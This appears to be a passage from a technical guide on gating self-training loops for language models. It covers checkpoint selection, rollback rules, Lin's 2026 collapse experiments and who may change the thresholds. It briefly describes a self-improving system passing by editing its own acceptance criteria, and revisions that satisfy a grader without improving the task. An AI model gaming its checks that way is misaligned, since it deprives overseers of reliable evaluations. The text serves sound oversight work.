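A self-training loop can use a control like Kaplan's copy trained on correct advice. Every few rounds, developers can train one copy of the current model on generated data and another on the same amount of trusted human data, with the same settings. If both copies move equally far from the current model but only the one trained on generated data refuses fewer harmful requests, the generated data is the likely cause. If both refuse fewer, the cause is probably the training procedure, and filtering the generated data more strictly will not fix it.

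## Stopping, keeping or rolling back a round

An alarm protects a model only if developers act on it. At the end of a round, they can accept the new version, repeat the round with different data, or go back to an earlier checkpoint. With a gate, this choice follows rules that the developers set before training starts.

### The gate algorithm

```
freeze the tests, thresholds, protected abilities and evaluator version

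for attempt = 1 to 3:
    generate and filter data with the last accepted model
    label every item with its round and attempt
    train from the last accepted model, saving checkpoints
    stop early if a quick held-out test shows a collapse

    for each checkpoint:
        measure the gain on the target task
        for each protected ability:
            estimate the chance of a decline beyond the tolerance,
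            against the last accepted model and the original model
    audit the evaluator on this attempt's data

    if the audit passes and some checkpoint is within every limit:
        pick the one with the largest target gain
        if fresh test items confirm the gain:
            accept it and end the round

    remove this attempt's data
    change the data mix or repair the evaluator

restore the last accepted model and ask people to investigate
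```

The rule for choosing a checkpoint is

maximise E[Δ_target] subject to P(Δ_j < −ε_j) ≤ α for every protected ability j

where Δ is the change in a score, ε_j is the decline that developers will tolerate in ability j, and α is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. If a test shows a change of d with a standard error of s, that chance is about Φ((−ε − d)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation treats every size of change as equally plausible before the test.

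Suppose developers run a loop that trains a model on maths, and they want to protect two abilities, coding and refusing harmful requests. The tolerances are 2 points for coding and 1 point for refusals, and α is 5%. The standard errors are 0.6 points for coding and 0.4 points for refusals. A test of 3,750 requests has a standard error of 0.4 points if 6% of the results change at random. The developers save three checkpoints.

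| Checkpoint | Maths | Coding | Chance of losing over 2 points | Refusals | Chance of losing over 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | +3.0 | −0.5 | 0.6% | −0.1 | 1.2% |
| Step 40 | +5.0 | −0.9 | 3.3% | −0.3 | 4.0% |
| Step 60 | +6.0 | −1.2 | 9.1% | −0.8 | 31% |

Step 60 has the largest gain but fails both limits, so step 40 is the best choice on this round's results alone. However, earlier rounds have already reduced refusals by 0.9 points, and the developers allow a total loss of 2 points from the original model. With a standard error of 0.5 points for that comparison, the chance of exceeding the total is 5.5% at step 40 and 2.3% at step 20. The gate therefore selects step 20, although its maths gain is two points smaller than step 40's.

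In the audit, reviewers find that 6 of 150 accepted training items are bad. The upper end of the 95% interval for the share of bad items is about 8.5%, below the developers' limit of 10%. With the audit passed and a maths gain of 2.6 points on fresh items, the developers accept the checkpoint. If the audit had failed, they would have repaired the evaluator and repeated the round, regardless of the test scores.

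### A model that improves and then collapses

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) examined when this decision has to be made in a loop. The experiments used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded outputs more probable, to train the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5 on competitive programming problems. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the unit tests and 0 otherwise.

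In one 200-step run of the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. Lin suggests that training narrowed the model around patterns that had earned rewards early on and overwrote its broader coding ability. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments did not measure diversity. The type of problem and the reward stayed the same throughout, so the model did not lose the skill by learning a different task. It had not learned to exploit the tests either, because the score that collapsed was the reward itself.

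Lin then trained for another 20 steps from three checkpoints of this run.

| Starting checkpoint | First score | Last score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 63% | 81% | 27% |
| Step 100 | 31% | 77% | 31% |
| Step 150 | 41% | 0% | 24% |

Lin concludes from the last scores that the choice of checkpoint matters greatly and that the model from step 150 could not recover. The averages are much weaker evidence for this, since they differ by only seven points and the model from step 100 has the highest.

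The last scores are unreliable because each step's score comes from 16 programs for one randomly chosen problem, according to the paper's appendix. Scores of 25% and 81% mean that 4 and 13 of the 16 programs were correct. A drop from 81% to 0% could mean that the model has collapsed or that the next problem was harder. Lin judges trends by five-step averages, which are more reliable but still cover only five problems.

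### KL penalties

A KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to a trusted reference during training. The model maximises

E[r] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where r is the reward, p is the current model, q is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lin tested it on the 7-billion-parameter model over three 50-step campaigns. A campaign is a short block of training that starts from the previous block's checkpoint, much like a round.

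| Penalty | End of campaign 1 | End of campaign 2 | End of campaign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| β = 0.05 | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| β rising from 0.01 to 0.03 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Every campaign peaked at 94% or more, but the penalty did not prevent the later fall. Lin argues that the penalty made matters worse by tying each new campaign to the damaged model from the last one. That cannot explain the fall in the first campaign, where the reference was still the original model. The paper gives only one series of results per setting, and the scores are noisy. With β = 0.05, for example, the first campaign ended at 7% and the second started at 56%, although the second supposedly began with the model produced by the first.

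A KL penalty may also fail for a more general reason: noisy updates can carry training to a much worse model even though the penalised objective favours the original. The original model has a reward of about 0.25 and a divergence of zero, so the penalty leaves its score unchanged. A collapsed model has almost no reward and a positive divergence, so its penalised score is about zero or less. A stronger penalty or smaller updates might prevent collapse, but at the strengths tested, a KL penalty was no substitute for stopping or rolling back.

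### Three levels of control

Lin next compared three ways to limit the damage over ten chained campaigns of 20 steps each.

When a campaign ends, CARE divides the final score by the peak score. It carries the highest-scoring checkpoint into the next campaign and limits that campaign to ten steps if the ratio is low. When its predictions turn out wrong, CARE also adjusts its threshold for a collapse, keeping it between 0.3 and 0.7.

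The early-stopping rule also carries the highest-scoring checkpoint forward. It sets the next campaign's length to the previous campaign's peak step plus three, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. Lin describes this as control within a campaign, but the rule does not react when the current campaign's score falls.

The third option replaces REINFORCE with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 programs pass, each passing program counts as +0.75 and each failing one as −0.25, instead of 1 and 0 under REINFORCE.

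| Model | Training | Control | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | REINFORCE | None | 4.9% | 2.1 to 9.5 | 5 |
| 3B | REINFORCE | CARE | 9.5% | 6.3 to 12.7 | 5 |
| 7B | REINFORCE | None | 11.8% | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| 7B | REINFORCE | CARE | 13.8% | 2.8 to 27.3 | 5 |
| 7B | REINFORCE | Early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
| 7B | GRPO | None | 20.7% | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |
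| 7B | GRPO | CARE | 20.4% | 10.9 to 28.6 | 5 |
| 7B | GRPO | Early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0 to 28.1 | 3 |

On the smaller model, CARE beat uncontrolled training in four of five seeds, by 11.1, 10.2, 1.7 and 1.7 points, and lost by 1.6 in the fifth. Lin reports a 95% interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points for the average difference, based on resampling these five numbers, but such intervals tend to be too narrow with so few runs. An ordinary t-interval runs from −2.4 to 11.7 points, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Early stopping reached 8.2% on this model and GRPO 6.8%.

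On the larger model, CARE had no clear benefit. It seemed to add 14.1 points after three seeds, but two more seeds reduced the difference to about two points. The early-stopping result is also based on three seeds and could shrink in the same way. A random search over learning rates and KL strengths reached 20.1%, again with three seeds, so the advantage of early stopping over other changes to training is uncertain.

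Performance still fell within campaigns under GRPO, by an average of 16.5 points from peak to end, compared with 17.6 under REINFORCE. But GRPO campaigns ended at a higher level, and later ones kept more of what earlier ones had gained.

Adding early stopping to GRPO improved two seeds by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third seed reached 65% in the seventh campaign, fell to 33% to 34% in the eighth and ninth, and ended the tenth at zero. A final gate that compared the model with the last accepted version would have restored the ninth campaign's model. Lin likewise suggests testing a restart or rollback rule for single campaigns next.

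In a separate comparison, the original 7-billion-parameter model, before self-training, scored 25.0% on held-out Python problems, higher than the average final score of every method in the table. This baseline comes from a single evaluation, and several of the intervals include 25%. Even so, comparing each chain's final version with the original model would have given little reason to accept the final version.

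### Why a check after the campaign comes too late

In the REINFORCE campaigns, about 78% of the score's fall from its peak to its final value happened in a single step. The score typically dropped below 30% of its peak around step 17 of 20. CARE calculates its ratio only after step 20, so it cannot stop the campaign before the collapse. It can still restore a checkpoint from before the fall if developers saved one, but the later steps are wasted.

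Smoothing the score adds further delay. Suppose the true score drops from 80% to 10%, and the alarm sounds when the average of the last five steps falls below 40%. That average is 66% one step after the drop, 52% after two and 38% after three, so the alarm doesn't sound until the third step.

Part of the apparent suddenness may come from the measurement. If each step tests one random problem, even an unchanged model will show large drops from one step to the next. Lin does not compare the campaigns with an unchanged model. A quick test with a fixed set of problems would show whether the falls are really sudden. With 300 problems, the standard error is at most about 3 points, small enough to detect a fall from 80% to 40% immediately.

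Lin also used the recorded scores to simulate a rule that stops a campaign after three consecutive declines. The simulated rule seemed to reach 34% to 35%, but the simulation counts the highest score so far as the result, which introduces the selection bias described in the section on held-out tests. The rule that actually controlled training reached 22.2%.

Changes in behaviour can give an earlier warning than the reward. In *What Broke & Why*, the number of turns a search agent took per task rose sharply about 15 steps before its reward collapsed. *What Broke & Why* recommends saving a checkpoint as soon as the number passes about 1.5 times its normal level, then lowering the learning rate or controlling the entropy. This threshold is a rule of thumb from runs of one agent. The agent's strategy has already changed by the time the signal appears, so developers also need an earlier checkpoint.

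How often a loop needs trusted information depends on how it fails. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which training alternated between a faulty verifier and a correct one. Using the correct verifier once every ten steps mostly fixed runs that would otherwise have levelled off. Runs that would have collapsed still did, slightly later, unless the correct verifier was used every second step. Occasional corrections can therefore be too rare to offset the errors made between them, but the experiments changed the training reward and did not add tests, so they do not give a testing schedule.

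A practical loop can run the quick test every few steps and the full suite at the end of each round. The quick test limits how far a collapse can go, and the full suite covers the protected abilities that a small test would miss.

### Lin's results on other abilities

CARE's design records how every change affects a set of abilities and limits the chance of a decline in each, as in the rule above. Lin ran a version that used only the ratio of final to peak pass@1 on the training task, so the experiments do not test the full design.

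After training, Lin evaluated some final models again on held-out Python problems, C++ problems and Python problems with non-English instructions.

| 7B model after five campaigns | Held-out Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 41.5% (31.6 to 56.0) | 16.0% |
| CARE | 26.8% (19.5 to 35.3) | 15.2% |

CARE did worse than ordinary training on the held-out Python problems, although the intervals overlap. In another table in the paper, which covers five-campaign chains, CARE did better, with 20.0% against 12.3% for ordinary training. The two evaluations used different problem sets, and each condition had three seeds. If the order depends on which problems are in the test, neither result is a sound basis for choosing a method.

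Every model scored about 0% on the non-English problems. Lin interprets the results as evidence that gains on the training task do not transfer. The results cannot show that training damaged other abilities, because the comparison has no score for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model and a score of zero cannot fall. The paper mentions a harder Python test but does not report its scores.

In one of four seeds, the model with the higher Python score had the lower C++ score, so using both scores in the gate could have led to a different choice. Lin tried a gate that also used C++ results, and it reached 15.1% on Python with three seeds, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary gate, but the intervals overlap heavily.

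There is little evidence of the collapse outside the Qwen-2.5 family. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rose from 0% to 32.8% and returned to 0% within 20 steps, but only in a single campaign with one seed. Qwen-2.5 was already old when the paper appeared in June 2026. Lin chose it for its stability and wide use, and does not claim that larger models or other kinds of training behave the same way.

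### False rollbacks

A strict gate also rejects good versions. In the worked example, the gate rejects a checkpoint if refusals appear to fall by more than about 0.34 points. A model whose refusals have not changed will fail this test by chance about 20% of the time. If ten protected abilities each had an independent test of the same size, a harmless version would fail at least one test 89% of the time. Using four times as many items per test would reduce this rate to less than 1%.

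Gao and colleagues saw both kinds of mistake when they tested their TRUST gate on agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. TRUST accepted an average of about 14% of the changes that were real improvements, compared with about 51% for a gate that accepted every higher score. The final gain was still slightly larger with TRUST, at 24.8 points compared with 23.6, because the agents kept what they had gained. Their largest loss along the way averaged 0.05 points with TRUST and 5.0 with the other gate. Stricter gates did much worse. One never accepted a change, and another accepted three across all its runs.

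A gate can miss many improvements without much harm when the next candidate takes little compute to produce, as a prompt does. Training a large model for another round takes far more. Missed improvements may have lowered the result in Lin's test of three 50-step campaigns, where a version of CARE without the adjustable threshold ended at 15.7%, compared with 22.5% for training without a gate. Lin attributes the difference to the gate intervening too often on too little evidence, though the intervals overlap.

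Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad version will pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that allows three revisions of a rejected prompt and then restores the last good one. If a worthless version has a 5% chance of passing, three independent attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to 14%. The chance can rise further when the loop explains each rejection, because the explanations may lead to revisions that satisfy the grader without improving performance on the task. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false pass to at most 5% by allowing each of the three attempts a chance of only about 1.7%.

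A margin of zero is too lenient for the same reason. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that changes an agent's software and accepts a change if the agent's score on a held-out set does not fall. A change that makes no difference would pass at least half the time. The order of the loop's checks is more useful than its acceptance rule. The loop first inspects the code, then runs it in isolation, then tests it on familiar cases, and uses the held-out set last. This saves computing and reduces how often the loop reuses the held-out items.

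### Checkpoints and contaminated data

Developers can roll back only if they have kept a good copy of the model. In Lin's experiments, each checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model took up about 46 gigabytes. Saving every step of a 200-step chain would take about 9 terabytes, and saving every fifth step would take about 1.8. Developers can save frequently during a round and delete most of these checkpoints once they accept a version. They should keep accepted versions for longer, because a slow decline may become visible only after several rounds, and they should keep the original model permanently.

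To allow training to resume properly, a checkpoint should include the weights, the evaluator version, the list of training items and the running averages of recent updates that most training methods keep. If only the weights are restored after a collapse, the existing averages can push the model in the same harmful direction again.

Restoring an earlier model leaves the bad data from later rounds in the training pool. Suppose a judge becomes too lenient in round 4 and developers notice in round 6. If each round adds 10,000 items to a shared pool, the pool contains 30,000 items that the faulty judge accepted. Returning to the model from round 3 and training on the same pool would bring the errors back. Developers have to remove those items or filter them again with a repaired judge.

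Faulty items can also remain in a replay memory, an archive of solutions or, like OpenAI's goblin examples, the training data of a later model. The algorithm therefore labels each item with its round and attempt. The label should also include the model that wrote the item and the evaluator that accepted it, so that developers can find everything a fault has affected.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a weight-training loop that makes such removal easier because it adds data in separate batches and trains each version on the base data plus all the batches it has kept. Later batches may still reflect what the loop learned from a dropped one. The loop keeps a batch if it improves the score on either the current diagnostic test or a fixed benchmark, provided the benchmark score doesn't fall by more than a small tolerance. The system averaged 73.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 66.4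 for a loop with fixed diagnostics. However, both loops started from the same recipe, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of the rule for keeping batches.

### Who may change the thresholds

A self-improving system that can edit its own acceptance criteria can pass by lowering them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a release gate that the system under test cannot edit. The gate also refuses any new version if only old test items are available, and it measures verified correctness without relying on the model's confidence. In one trial, a small model improved from 20% to 70% on held-out questions by adopting a better strategy. On tasks that a model already solved, the gate correctly accepted no new versions.

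In *Sage-Evolve-Preview*, an agent may change its prompts, tools and choice of diagnostic tests, but not the evaluator, the fixed benchmark or the data checks. Each change must fix past failures without making previously correct decisions wrong. CARE is less strict because it adjusts its threshold after a wrong prediction. Such adjustments can loosen the threshold over many rounds unless its limits are fixed.

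People can weaken a gate too, especially when a promising version narrowly fails it. To reduce this risk, developers can apply any looser threshold only from the next round and require approval from someone who is not responsible for the target score. They should also apply the new threshold to past rounds to see which decisions it would reverse. A stricter threshold can take effect immediately if a new danger appears.

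### Response rules in the 2026 review

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) proposes a broader set of response rules. In each round, developers track coverage of rare cases, diversity (such as entropy and distinct n-grams), and how quickly the error falls as data or computing increases. Each measure has a green, amber and red range, based on its normal variation. Amber puts training into a guarded mode, which the review does not define in detail. Red triggers four steps in order.

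| Step after a red signal | Related experiments |
|---|---|
| Use a smaller share of synthetic data | In Zhang's *Silent Collapse* experiments, less synthetic data helped, but a constant share did as well as one that responded to falling entropy |
| Sample more varied output, for example at a higher temperature | With replaced data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose more slowly at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.3, but they did not raise it in response to an alarm |
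| Add human data or give it more weight | Zhang partly repaired collapsed models with 10% real data |
| Return to the last stable checkpoint | Lin continued training once from each of three checkpoints, with very noisy scores |

Xie and Hu ran no experiments, and none of the experiments in the table tests the three ranges or the whole sequence. The effect of SAHOO's stopping rules is similarly untested, because its developers never ran the loop without them. The review also suggests limits on synthetic data of 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for instruction-following models and 10% for safety-critical reasoning. It gives no calculation or experiment to support these figures, so they are at most starting points for a developer's own tests.

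The gate algorithm tests target accuracy and protected abilities directly, while the review's procedure mostly tracks signs of lost variety. A model could keep its entropy and rare words and still stop refusing harmful requests. The algorithm also starts each new attempt from the last accepted model, while the review's procedure restores a checkpoint only as the fourth step. If variety falls slowly, changing the data may be enough. After a sudden collapse, developers should restore the model first, because raising the temperature of a damaged model would add more of its errors to the training data.
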